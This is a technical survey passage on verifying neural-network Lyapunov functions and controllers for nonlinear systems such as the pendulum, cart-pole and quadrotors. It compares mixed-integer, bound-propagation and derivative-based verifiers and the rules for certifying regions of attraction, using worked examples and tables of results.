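For a term with several variables, Wu and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension. Suppose the term is convex in xᵢ and monotone in each of the other variables. For the upper bound, they fix the other variables at the endpoints that make the term largest and use the chord in xᵢ. For the lower bound, they fix them at the endpoints that make the term smallest and use a tangent. If the term is concave in xᵢ, the upper bound uses a tangent and the lower bound uses the chord.

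Sidrane and colleagues choose the tangent point that minimises the area between the line and the curve, and they prove that this point is always the midpoint of the interval. An inexact choice makes the bound looser but still valid, because a tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve.

If several variables qualify as xᵢ, each gives its own pair of bounds, and weighted averages of them are also valid bounds. Wu and colleagues choose the weights that make the gap smallest. The paper requires only that the weights add up to 1, but they must also be non-negative, or the average may no longer be a bound.

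The error in these bounds is no longer second-order once the other variables matter. The planar drone's equations contain products such as speed times rotation rate. For a product xy on a cell where x and y both run from 0.5 to 1, setting y to its endpoints gives 0.5x ≤ xy ≤ x, with a gap of up to 0.5. Averaging these bounds with 0.5y ≤ xy ≤ y doesn't lower that maximum. Halving the cell's width only about halves the gap, so the error is first-order again.

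A plane that tilts in both directions gives tighter bounds. The tangent plane at the centre, 0.75x + 0.75y − 0.5625, differs from xy by (x − 0.75)(y − 0.75), which is at most 0.0625 in absolute value. Shifting the plane up and down by 0.0625 therefore gives upper and lower bounds on the product that are 0.125 apart. Halving both sides of the cell cuts this gap to a quarter.

OVERT, an earlier method by Sidrane and colleagues, avoids the problem differently. It breaks the equations into sums and functions of one variable, rewriting each product as exp(log x + log y) after shifting the variables so that the logarithms exist. It then encloses each function between chains of chords and tangents. One mixed-integer programme encodes several pieces, so greater accuracy requires more binary variables instead of more cells. OVERT also moves every bound outward slightly so that rounding errors can't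 invalidate it. In the published pendulum example, the bounds move by 0.01, far more than the gap between chord and tangent on a cell 0.1 wide.

OVERT proves properties over a fixed number of steps, for example that a pendulum's angle stays within a limit for the first ten, but it doesn't prove stability. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) continues this line of work. It encloses each component of f in a polyhedral set and encodes the set and the controller together as an MILP. Wu and colleagues extend this work by using such enclosures inside a Lyapunov condition, which compares V at two states.

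### The bounds behind the published results

In their appendix, Wu and colleagues list the bounds they used for the plant in each experiment, and none of these is the Lipschitz bound of Theorem B.1 alone.

| System | Nonlinear terms | Source of the bounds | Variables split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | sin θ | alpha-beta-CROWN | Angle |
| Path tracking | sin θ and a fraction with cos θ | alpha-beta-CROWN for the sine, concave or convex shape for the fraction | Angle error |
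| Cart with a pole | Six fractions with sines and cosines, two of which also contain the squared rotation rate | Separate bounds for each function | Pole angle and its rate |
| Planar drone | x cos y, x sin y and xy | Separate bounds for each function | Tilt, two speeds, rotation rate |

For the cart, the starting cells are 0.1 wide in the pole's angle and rate, and half as wide near upright. For the drone, they are 0.25 wide in the tilt and 0.5 in the speeds and rotation rate. Neither system needs splits along the position. On the verified boxes, where every variable runs from −1 to 1, this gives 412 cells for the cart and 512 for the drone before any refinement.

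The exact formula also matters for the path-tracking model, whose state consists of a vehicle's distance from a circular path and its angle error. In Wu and colleagues' version, the denominator of the fraction in the dynamics contains the rate at which the distance changes, which depends only on the angle. The fraction is therefore a function of one variable, concave for angles within 90 degrees of zero and convex outside that range, so a chord and a tangent suffice to bound it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli put the distance itself in the denominator, so the fraction depends on two variables. The two papers therefore analyse slightly different plants under the same benchmark name.

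The theorem proves that the verifier is sound for any Lipschitz plant with a known λ, but the results on speed and the size of the verified regions come from experiments with known formulas, which made it possible to isolate the nonlinear terms and use their shape. Those results don't show how the method would perform on a black-box simulator. The pendulum example suggests it would need far more cells, with an MILP for each, whereas the grid test needs only one evaluation of V and the loop per point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments don't test this case either, since they reuse Wu and colleagues' cells and take their bounds on f from alpha-beta-CROWN.

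### V and π are still ReLU networks

The method drops the ReLU assumption only for the plant, so the networks must still use ReLU. One could enclose a tanh unit between lines, as with the sine, but the networks would then add their own errors, and the verifier would have to split cells to reduce those too.

The encoding also needs a valid range for every unit. A range that is too narrow cuts off true outputs and makes the proof unsound. No fixed large number is safe, because multiplying a Lyapunov function V by 1,000 gives another Lyapunov function. Wu and colleagues pass intervals through the networks on each cell, take the largest magnitude M that occurs in any layer, and use the range from −M to M for every unit.

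This is sound but wasteful. When the solver relaxes the binary variables, a unit with input 0 may output as much as M/2. Units that are always on or always off in the cell also get unnecessary binary variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid both problems by keeping a separate range for each unit.

The method also allows V to be quadratic in the outputs of a ReLU-based network. The main design is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G changes distances by a factor of at least μ and at most ν. This keeps V between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, so there is no need to check that V is positive. The change in V is then a difference of two quadratics, which turns the MILP into a nonconvex MIQP. Another design adds ε‖x‖₂² to a convex ReLU network. Replacing that term with ε‖x‖₁ makes the problem an MILP again.

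### A gradient search before the solver

Running the solver after every training update would waste most of its work, because the next update changes V and π. Wu and colleagues look for counterexamples with projected gradient descent instead. To test the decrease condition, let F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), the amount by which V falls. Starting from random states, the search repeats

x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇F(x))),

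where α is the step size and clip moves the state back into the region if it has left. Each coordinate moves by α in the direction that makes V fall by less. For the positivity condition, F is V itself. The minus sign follows the conference slides by Wu and colleagues; the paper prints a plus, which would lead away from violations.

The search can find a violation in one step, as it does for the failed candidate V = θ² + ω². At θ = 0.1, ω = 0.5, V falls by 0.098 under the linear controller. One step with α = 0.1 leads to θ = 0.2, ω = 0.4, where V rises by 0.105.

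The search evaluates the true f, with no enclosure, so every violation it finds is real. But it can get stuck or start in the wrong place, so it may miss violations. The solver runs last because it can prove that no violations exist, although those it finds may not be real. In the pendulum experiment, using only the MILP to find counterexamples raised the training time from about 8 seconds to more than 300.

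For each update, Wu and colleagues combine three sets of states. The first contains the violations and near-violations that the gradient search has just found. The second is a random draw from a buffer, which starts with random states from the region and collects later finds. Without this broad sample, training could distort V away from the counterexamples. The third contains every counterexample the MILP has returned so far, kept because the gradient search missed them.

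After a fixed number of updates, the verifier checks every cell. If some fail, it checks only those cells in later calls until they all pass, which saves time when the checks can't run in parallel. It then has to check every cell again, because retraining may have broken the decrease condition in a cell that passed earlier.

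## When does a verified decrease give a region of attraction?

The function V = 10θ² + (ω + 1.2θ)² falls at every state of the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1 except upright, but this doesn't prove that the pendulum returns to upright from every state in the box. In one step from θ = 1, ω = 0, V falls from 11.44 to 10.37, but the velocity goes to −1.81, which is outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover the next step.

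A verified decrease in V gives a region of attraction if it holds throughout a forward invariant set, which is a set where the next state of every state also lies in the set. Trajectories that start in such a set stay in it, so they never reach a state where the decrease is unchecked. The box often isn't invariant, so verifiers look for an invariant sublevel set of V inside it. They also have to handle states near the equilibrium, where the decrease tends to zero and numerical checks fail.

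### The lowest value on the boundary

In continuous time, a trajectory must cross the boundary of the box to leave it. Let ρ be the smallest value of V on the boundary. A trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ can't leave, because V would have to rise to at least ρ, and V decreases inside the box. Dai and colleagues use the same rule in discrete time, where a state can jump over the boundary and land where V is below ρ but its decrease hasn't been verified.

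A loop with one state variable shows the failure. The box is [−1, 1], and V is a ReLU network that joins these points with straight lines:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

V increases beyond these points on both sides. The next state is 0 when the current state x is between −1 and 0.3. It then decreases linearly to −2 at x = 0.6 and stays at −2 up to x = 1. A state that reaches −2 remains there.

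V falls at every state in the box except 0. For x between 0.3 and 0.6, V is at least 1.2, and at the next state it is at most 1. For x from 0.6 to 1, V is at least 0.5 and drops to 0.25. The smallest value of V on the boundary is 1, so the rule accepts x = 0.75, where V is 0.5. But the system jumps from there to −2 and never returns.

The example needs the second dip in V because the loop is continuous. For a continuous loop, the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the equilibrium is always safe. The next states from that piece form a connected set that also contains the equilibrium. V is below ρ at all of them, so none lies on the boundary of the box, and the whole set must be inside it. In the example, this piece runs from −1 to 0.25, and all its states go to 0 in one step. Dai and colleagues' networks are continuous, so their rule is valid if they keep only the piece around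 the equilibrium. But with six state variables, it can be hard to tell whether two states belong to the same piece.

The rule is also valid if V rises along every ray from the equilibrium, because every state outside the box then has a higher V than some state on the boundary. Quadratic and convex Lyapunov functions have this property, and so does the network of Wang, Andersson and Tron, whose units never decrease along their own directions. The argument doesn't use continuity, so it also applies to plants with discontinuous dynamics.

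### A shell that holds every next state

Wu and colleagues reject the boundary rule for discrete time and minimise V over a shell around the box instead. Let the box be the states with ‖x‖∞ ≤ γ, where ‖x‖∞ is the largest component in absolute value. Let B be at least γ and large enough that no state in the box has a next state with ‖x‖∞ above B. Then compute

V* = min V(x) over γ ≤ ‖x‖∞ ≤ B,

and choose any ρ below V*. Theorem 3.1 in their paper shows that a state in the box with V ≤ ρ can't leave the box in the next step.

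Suppose first that the state lies where the verifier has proved the decrease. Then V at the next state is below ρ, and so below V*. The next state cannot be outside the box, because it would then be in the shell, where V is at least V*. It is therefore in the box and, since V is below ρ, in the sublevel set.

The verifier leaves out the small ball ‖x‖∞ < ε, where the decrease may fail. For states in this ball, the theorem requires the box to be large enough, with γ ≥ L_f max(1, L_π + 1) ε, and the controller's output at the equilibrium to be within ε of the input that holds the plant there. These conditions ensure that the next state is in the box, though not necessarily in the sublevel set.

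V is a ReLU network, so an MILP can compute V*. For the pendulum with γ = 12, the formula in Wu and colleagues' appendix gives

B = 12 + 0.05 × (0.74 + 6 + 1.2)/0.0375 ≈ 22.6.

It includes friction as if friction could speed the pendulum up. The one-step map gives a maximum of 0.981 + 0.867 × 12 + 1.333 × 6 ≈ 19.4. A shell that is too wide is still safe, but it may include states with low V and so reduce ρ.

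Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the same rule and reprove it as their Proposition 1. They also train on samples from a region larger than the box, which may help keep V high in the shell. In the proposition, they define the sublevel set over the whole state space and assume that it lies inside the box. It isn't guaranteed to, because a neural V could be low again beyond the shell. Their algorithm avoids this problem by returning only states inside the box.

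### Checking the next state directly

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, make the jump part of the verified condition. For a level ρ and a rate κ > 0, every state x in the box must satisfy at least one of these:

- V(x) ≥ ρ;
- V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state is in the box.

Let S be the set of states in the box with V < ρ. From any state in S, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so it is in S too. Each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so the trajectory converges.

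This condition doesn't involve V outside the box, so low values of V there don't invalidate it. It also lets S reach the boundary of the box and be cut off there. In Yang and colleagues' example, the next state is 0.9x, V is x₁² + x₂² and the box is the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1. The boundary rule certifies the unit disc, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

For the one-variable loop above, the rules give these results:

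| Rule | Certified states |
|---|---|
| Boundary rule | −1 to 0.25, and wrongly 0.67 to 1 |
| Boundary rule, piece around 0 only | −1 to 0.25 |
| Shell rule | −0.25 to 0.06 |
| Next state checked directly | −0.5 to 0.125 |

The shell rule is limited by V(−2) = 0.25, although no state near 0 jumps to −2. The direct check can raise ρ to 0.5, where it meets the second dip.

The direct check enlarges the region more for the pendulum. With V = 10θ² + (ω + 1.2θ)² and the linear controller, V is at least 0.874 on the boundary of the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1, which gives the ellipse that covers 22% of the box. The shell rule gives the same ellipse because V is quadratic. The pendulum steps out of the box only from states where V is at least 3.1, so the direct check can use ρ = 3.1, and S then covers just under half of the box.

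Yang and colleagues say that all earlier work uses the boundary rule, including that of Wu and colleagues, but Wu and colleagues use the shell. Yang and colleagues also object that earlier methods require V to decrease on the whole box, even at states that end up outside the certified set. This objection applies to both rules. When they trained a controller for a planar quadrotor, a gradient search could always find violations of this stricter requirement. They verified a controller once they required the decrease only where V < ρ.

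Because ρ is now part of the condition, each new value of ρ needs another verification run. Yang and colleagues search for the largest ρ by bisection, whereas the shell rule needs only one minimisation after the box has been verified.

A network can also satisfy the condition trivially by making V so large almost everywhere that hardly any states have V < ρ. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition with ρ fixed at 1, and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever too few random states in the box have V < 1.

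### What a proof with a hole guarantees

All three rules assume that trajectories inside the set keep approaching the equilibrium. If the verifier leaves out a ball around the equilibrium, it proves only a weaker property, which Wu and colleagues call ε-stability. A pair (V, π) is ε-stable on a region if V(0) = 0 and, at every state of the region with ‖x‖∞ ≥ ε, V is positive and falls by more than a fixed ζ > 0.

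Their Theorem 2.2 gives three results for trajectories that start in the sublevel set. First, the state enters the ball within about V(x(0))/ζ steps, because otherwise V would become negative outside the ball, where it must be positive.

The state may then leave the ball again, since V can rise inside it, but a single step can't take it far. Let u₀ be the input that holds the equilibrium, and suppose π(0) differs from u₀ by at most c₁ε. From a state in the ball, the input differs from u₀ by at most (L_π + c₁)ε, so the next state satisfies

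‖x(next)‖∞ ≤ L_f max(1, L_π + c₁) ε.

V at the next state is at most L_V times this. With

c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + c₁),

V is therefore at most c₂ε after any step from inside the ball. Outside the ball, V decreases until the state re-enters it. So V eventually stays at or below c₂ε, and the state returns to the ball infinitely often. This requires c₂ε to be below ρ and the ball of radius c₂ε to fit inside the box.

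For the pendulum with ε = 0.1, L_V = 1 and the linear controller, c₁ is 0 and

c₂ε = 1 × 3.18 × 2.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.94.

This guarantee is weak. With L_V = 1, V is at most ‖x‖∞, so the set V ≤ 0.94 contains the square |θ|, |ω| ≤ 0.94, which has 88 times the area of the hole. Much of the looseness comes from multiplying L_f and L_π. Substituting the controller into the one-step map shows that one step from the hole reaches a state with ‖x‖∞ ≤ 0.21, so the same proof works with 0.21 in place of 0.94.

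Wu and colleagues expect the theorem's size conditions to be easy to meet when the box is much larger than the hole. The pendulum meets them easily, because 0.94 is far below 12. For the cart with a pole, the box has half-width 1 and ε is again 0.1. The gains of the initial linear controller add up to 48.5, and L_f is at least 1.59, so c₂ε is at least 7.7. A ball of that radius doesn't fit in the box. A direct calculation again gives a smaller bound, with one step from the hole leading to at most about 0.34. The trained controller has different constants and needs the same kind of check.

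The theorem's third result is that the state ends up as close to the equilibrium as desired if ε is small enough. The result assumes that V and π stay fixed as ε shrinks, so a V verified at ε = 0.1 must be verified again at the smaller ε. The required decrease ζ must also shrink, until it reaches the solver's tolerance. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who also exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, acknowledge that this can give practical stability but not asymptotic stability.

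### Closing the hole with a local quadratic function

If the loop is smooth at the equilibrium, a second Lyapunov function can take over inside the hole. Write the loop as f(x) = Ax + r(x), where A is the linearisation and ‖r(x)‖ ≤ M‖x‖². A bound on the second derivatives gives M. If the linear loop with matrix A is stable, it has a quadratic Lyapunov function W(x) = xᵀPx with AᵀPA − P = −I. In Euclidean norms,

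W(next) − W(x) ≤ −‖x‖² (1 − 2‖PA‖M‖x‖ − ‖P‖M²‖x‖²).

The bracket is positive when ‖x‖ is small enough, so W decreases there. The linearisation theorem in Bof et al. shows only that such a neighbourhood exists. Verification also requires its size, which the inequality provides.

The two certificates can be combined if some sublevel set of W contains the hole and lies in the region where W decreases. The decrease in V ensures that the state enters the hole at least once, and the decrease in W then ensures that it converges to the equilibrium. The state may leave the hole after entering it, but it stays in the sublevel set of W, so c₂ is no longer needed.

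For the pendulum with the linear controller, the hand-checked function can serve as W. On the square |θ|, |ω| ≤ 0.1, W is at most 0.148, below the level 0.874 at which its ellipse touches the boundary of the larger box. Therefore, any V that passes Wu and colleagues' check outside the square and has an invariant sublevel set proves full convergence for this controller. After a trajectory first enters the square, its angle stays within 0.13 and its velocity within 0.42.

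A ReLU controller is smooth at the equilibrium only if none of its kinks passes through that point. Leaving out the bias terms, which Wu and colleagues suggest as a simple way to get π(0) = 0, makes every unit's kink pass through the origin, so the closed loop usually has no linearisation there. Dai and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, instead subtract the network's value at the equilibrium, which also gives the required output there but allows the biases to move the kinks elsewhere.

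### What exact ReLU verification can do there

When the plant model, controller and V are all ReLU networks, kinks at the equilibrium x = 0 are not a problem. Close enough to 0, the only kinks are those that pass through 0, so halving x halves both V and its change over one step. Therefore, if V decreases over one step from every point on the boundary of a small enough box around 0, it also decreases from every point inside except 0.

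In exact arithmetic, Dai and colleagues' check therefore needs no hole around the equilibrium. Scaling could also avoid the problem of the solver's tolerance, which is about 10⁻⁶. Interval arithmetic can find a box in which every unit that is clearly on or off at the equilibrium stays that way. The solver then has to prove the decrease only on the boundary of that box, where the decrease may be far larger than 10⁻⁶. The result still holds only for the ReLU model.

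### Why a Lipschitz constant is not enough

A piecewise affine V can also work all the way to the equilibrium when the plant keeps its sine, provided the bounds on the sine are tight enough. Take V = 4|θ| + |s| with s = ω + 1.2θ, and the cell 0 ≤ θ ≤ 0.1, which has θ = 0 at its edge. The chord from 0 and the tangent at 0 confine 0.981 sin θ to between 0.979θ and 0.981θ. Both lines are exact at 0, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to θ. The change in V is then at most

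−0.23θ − 0.42|s|,

so V falls by at least 5% at every state in the cell except the equilibrium. The required decrease has to be a fraction of V, as in Yang and colleagues' condition, because V can't fall by a fixed ζ where V itself is smaller than ζ. Yang and colleagues also make their verifier favour splits at the equilibrium, where it needs the tightest bounds.

The Lipschitz bound anchored at 0 only limits 0.981 sin θ to between −0.981θ and 0.981θ. At s = 0, this allows V to rise by 43%, from 4θ to 5.73θ. The percentage is the same for every θ, so shrinking the cell doesn't help.

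Adding samples doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a loop with one state variable has its equilibrium at 0 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the next state is x/2 at every sample x. Let r be the distance from 0 to the nearest nonzero sample. Another loop with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could match all the samples but leave every state within r/4 of 0 unchanged, so the nonzero states there would never converge to 0. Between distances r/4 and r, the next state's distance from 0 would rise with slope 1/3, reaching r/2 at the sample. A constant below 1 would rule this out, because every step would then bring the state closer to 0, but the constant for the pendulum under the linear controller is 2.09 near upright.

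## What is gained by using the formula of the dynamics?

Knowing that the pendulum's only nonlinear term is a sine greatly reduces the number of cells that the mixed-integer method needs. Bound propagation uses this kind of knowledge throughout. The user writes the plant f, the controller π and V in terms of operations such as sums, products, sines and ReLUs, and the verifier encloses each operation between linear functions. The plant need not be a ReLU network, and the user does not have to supply a Lipschitz constant.

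### Linear bounds through a sine, a product and a ReLU

The planar drone's equations contain terms such as v sin θ, a speed times the sine of the tilt. Take the expression

e = max(0, v sin θ − 0.3) − v

on the cell where θ and v both lie between 0.5 and 1, and suppose a proof needs e < 0. The true maximum is −0.379, at θ = 1 and v = 0.5.

Interval arithmetic passes a range through each operation. The sine lies between 0.479 and 0.841, the product between 0.240 and 0.841, and the ReLU's output between 0 and 0.541. Since v is at least 0.5, this only shows that e is at most 0.041, so the proof fails. The bound subtracts v = 0.5 from the ReLU's output at v = 1, but v can't have both values at once.

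Linear bounds avoid this by keeping v in the formula. Write s for sin θ, p for the product vs and r for the ReLU's output. On this cell,

s ≤ 0.732θ + 0.133
p ≤ 0.842v + 0.5s − 0.421
r ≤ 0.9(p − 0.3) + 0.055.

The bound on s is a tangent to the sine, and the bound on r is a chord of the ReLU. The bound on p holds because (v − 0.5)(0.842 − s) is never negative. Substituting each line into the next gives

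e ≤ 0.330θ − 0.242v − 0.534,

which is at most −0.325 on the cell, so the proof succeeds. Here every bounded quantity enters with a positive coefficient, so upper bounds are enough. A negative coefficient would call for the lower bound.

If the proof required e < −0.35, the verifier would have to split the cell, for example at θ = 0.75. In the upper half, v sin θ is always above 0.3, so the ReLU is active and needs no approximation. The new upper bounds on e are about −0.376 in the upper half and −0.41 in the lower half, both below −0.35.

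The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN repeats this process on large batches of cells on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the ReLUs' lower bounds, which it tunes to tighten the result. The β refers to multipliers that account for splits on individual units. For Lyapunov problems with few state variables, Yang and colleagues configure it to split the state box instead of individual units.

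### Discrete time: Yang and Shi

Yang and colleagues work in discrete time and added support for trigonometric functions to the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. They use it to check, in a single computation, that the decrease condition holds and that the next state stays in the box. Their networks use leaky ReLU, and the Lyapunov function V is either a quadratic function or the sum of such a network and a 1-norm. The method also accepts other activations for which the verifier has linear bounds.

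They first tested the verifier on networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code. It took 129 s on the cart-pole, where the mixed-integer method took 448 s, and 217 s on the planar drone, where the mixed-integer method took 1,935 s. On the pendulum it was slower, at 11.3 s against 7.8 s, mostly because of start-up time.

The drone comparison exposed an error in Wu and colleagues' code. Their method should exclude only the small box where every state component is below 0.1 in size, but the code excluded every state with any component that small. In six dimensions, this excluded 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the box with half-width 1. With the corrected code, Yang and colleagues could not get training to succeed on this system.

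They also produced what they believe are the first certificates for neural controllers that receive only measurements, not the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the measurements, so the proof has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. In one task, a pendulum's controller receives the angle but not the velocity, and its torque is limited to a third of mgl. With that limit, the motor can lift the pendulum upright from rest only if it leans by less than about 19 degrees. In another task, a quadrotor holds its height using simulated lidar readings.

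Shi and colleagues keep the same condition and verifier but change the training. Each training example is a cell instead of a point, and the main loss is the certified upper bound on the violation over that cell. Linear bounds are differentiable in the network weights, so training can lower them directly. After each pass through the data, the program takes each cell whose bound still fails and splits it along the axis that lowers the loss most. The final verification starts from these cells. The controllers use ReLU. V is a leaky ReLU network for the pendulum and path tracking, and quadratic for the other systems.

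The table gives verification times and the volumes of the certified regions, which are estimated from grid points. The first pendulum has the same constants and 0.05 s step as the worked example. The quadrotors and the systems with partial measurements use a 0.01 s step.

| System | Variables in the proof | Yang and colleagues: time, volume | Shi and colleagues: time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 6 Nm | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 |
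| Pendulum, 0.75 Nm | 2 | 25 s, 187 | 2.2 s, 458 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s, 6.3 | 5.3 s, 12.2 |
| Path tracking, larger steering limit | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | No result | 2.7 s, 1.35 |
| Planar drone | 6 | No result | 16 s, 47 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 |
| 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the 6 Nm pendulum, the larger region covers 88% of the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 12. The lidar quadrotor's region grew by a factor of 164, but in eight dimensions this makes it only about 1.9 times as wide along each axis. It still covers just 0.1% of its box.

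Part of the reduction in verification time comes from moving work into training. Shi and colleagues' method took 1.51 hours in total for the 2D quadrotor, compared with 1.24 hours for the older method, but it reduced the total for the lidar quadrotor from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

Shi and colleagues' method uses far more cells than the mixed-integer method. Wu and colleagues started with 412 cells for the cart and solved a mixed-integer programme on each, whereas Shi and colleagues ended training on the cart with 3.8 million. For the lidar quadrotor, alpha-beta-CROWN processed 2.7 billion cells in 0.8 hours, nearly a million per second.

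### Continuous time and dReal

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use alpha-beta-CROWN for continuous-time systems in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. The decrease condition ∇V·f < 0 contains the gradient of V, so the verifier also has to bound the derivatives of the activations. The controller ends in a tanh and V in a sigmoid, and Li and colleagues derived new linear bounds for the bell-shaped derivatives of both. Bounding the product of the gradient and the plant dynamics f is harder, because linear bounds on products are loose.

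The training uses Zubov's theorem, by which a suitable function stays below 1 inside the true region of attraction and tends to 1 at its edge. The learned V therefore also estimates the region. Li and colleagues draw training points from both sides of the estimated edge and enlarge the box to contain the trajectories that converge. They then search for counterexamples and use them to refine the networks.

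| System | Variables | Volume, Li and colleagues | Volume, Shi and colleagues' method | Evidence for the larger region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | Proof, 3.6 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | Proof, 21 h |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | Gradient search found no violation |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | No result | Over a million simulated trajectories converged |

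The pendulum's region is five times as large as the whole box that Shi and colleagues searched, so much of the gain comes from allowing a larger box. The plants also differ, since one controller acts continuously and the other in discrete steps. For the quadrotors, the table compares an unproved region with either a proved region or no region.

For the 2D quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved that trajectories can't leave the set V ≤ 0.2. They checked that V decreases everywhere in the thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This is enough in continuous time because a trajectory has to cross the shell to leave the set, but in discrete time a state could jump over it.

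Most earlier continuous-time work used dReal, an SMT solver for formulas with real numbers and functions such as sine and tanh. It splits the box into cells and uses interval arithmetic to discard those that can't contain a violation. If it discards every cell, the condition holds. Otherwise it reports a possible violation, checked only to within a tolerance δ, so false alarms are unavoidable close to the equilibrium.

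dReal's interval bounds lose the link between repeated variables, as in the failed proof for e above, and it runs only on ordinary processors. On six problems with two state variables, dReal took between 114 s and 11 hours, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 3 to 4 s. dReal returned no result for the cart.

### Bounds from second and third derivatives

A formula also gives derivatives. Wei and colleagues, who work in continuous time too, bound a function Φ on a cell from its value and derivatives at the centre x_m. Let v hold the cell's half-widths, and let K, H and T bound the first, second and third derivatives. On the cell, Φ is at least each of these:

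Φ(x_m) − K‖v‖
Φ(x_m) − |∇Φ(x_m)|·v − ½H‖v‖²
Φ(x_m) − |∇Φ(x_m)|·v − ½vᵀ|∇²Φ(x_m)|v − ⅙T‖v‖²‖v‖₁

Norms without a subscript are Euclidean, and bars around derivatives denote entrywise absolute values. The pendulum term 0.981 sin θ has a true minimum of 0.4703 on the cell from 0.5 to 0.6. The Lipschitz bound is too low by 0.0066, the next bound by 0.0006 and the last by 0.00004.

The method needs H and T for the neural network V, so Wei and colleagues build V from layers that guarantee a chosen Lipschitz constant and derive H and T from the weights. All of these bounds require V to have three continuous derivatives, so they use activations such as tanh or softplus in V. The controller may use any continuous activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including ReLU. Clipping the controller's output at the input limits makes the decrease condition non-smooth, so this condition needs a specially derived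 bound.

With a two-layer V, their verifier proved the decrease condition in 0.7 s for a pendulum, 13 s for the cart, 8.4 minutes for the 2D quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables. On the pendulum, alpha-beta-CROWN took 4.4 s, and two of dReal's four runs timed out after an hour. On most of the other systems, alpha-beta-CROWN stopped with invalid numbers while computing bounds. This is a software failure, so it is little evidence of how tight the bounds would have been.

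### A ReLU V with exact smooth dynamics

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines a ReLU network for V with the exact formula for a smooth closed loop in continuous time. The tool of the same name first lists the pieces on which V is affine, crossing from each piece into its neighbours. It checks that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners of each piece. To check that V decreases, it uses bound propagation to enclose only the plant's rates of change, because the gradient of V is constant on each piece. If the bounds are too loose, the tool tightens them with linear programmes that use the piece's exact shape, and then splits the piece.

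The function V = 4|θ| + |s|, with s = ω + 1.2θ, has four pieces. Where θ and s are both positive, V = 5.2θ + ω. Under the linear controller its rate of change in continuous time is

dV/dt = 19.6 sin θ − 52.7θ − 23.5ω.

On this piece, ω is at least −1.2θ, so the rate is at most 19.6 sin θ − 24.5θ. This is negative, and showing that requires bounding only the sine term.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a V is co-NP-complete. This means that a "no" answer has a short proof, here a counterexample, and that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. The result applies separately to positivity and to the decrease condition. The decrease condition is hard to check even with quadratic dynamics, because it involves maximising a quadratic function over a polytope. Membership in co-NP assumes that a counterexample can be checked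 in polynomial time, which is not obvious for a plant whose dynamics include sines.

Some networks may be quick to check even though the problem is hard in the worst case. If the corners of all the pieces are known, positivity can be checked in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in listing the pieces. The table gives times for valid Lyapunov functions. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor and alpha-beta-CROWN on a graphics processor.

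| System | Variables | Hyperlyve | Alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with tanh controller | 2 | 6.5 s | 14.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 8.4 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 143 s | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |
| Epidemic on six nodes | 6 | 3.4 s | 21.8 s | Over 1 h |
| Epidemic on ten nodes | 10 | About 3 s | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |

Training and verification together took 11 s for the pendulum, 77 s for the ten-node epidemic model and 53 minutes for the arm. The epidemic models are quick despite their many variables because V has few pieces, about 100 for ten nodes compared with roughly 10,000 for the Lorenz system. The tool leaves out only a box of half-width 10⁻⁶ around the equilibrium.

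Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified and compare it with other methods' regions of attraction without checking that trajectories stay in the box. One of their test systems is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ on the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the state leaves the box at once. This system is stable from every starting state, but the Lyapunov function's decrease inside the box doesn't prove it.

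### What would change in discrete time

In discrete time, the verifier must also determine which piece of V contains the next state. With V = 4|θ| + |s| and steps of 0.05 seconds, every state in the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1 where θ and s are both positive moves to the piece where θ is positive and s is negative. From that piece, the next state can land in three of the four pieces.

If V is aᵢ·x + bᵢ on piece i, the condition becomes

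aⱼ·f(x) + bⱼ < aᵢ·x + bᵢ

for every x in piece i whose next state lies in piece j. The set of such x usually has curved edges, because f is nonlinear, so a linear programme can no longer describe it exactly. The 37 pieces of the pendulum's V in Hyperlyve's experiments would make up to 1,369 pairs, and the Lorenz system's 10,868 pieces up to 118 million. Short time steps would rule out most pairs, since the state can't move far. The list would also have to include pieces outside the box if the next state can land there.

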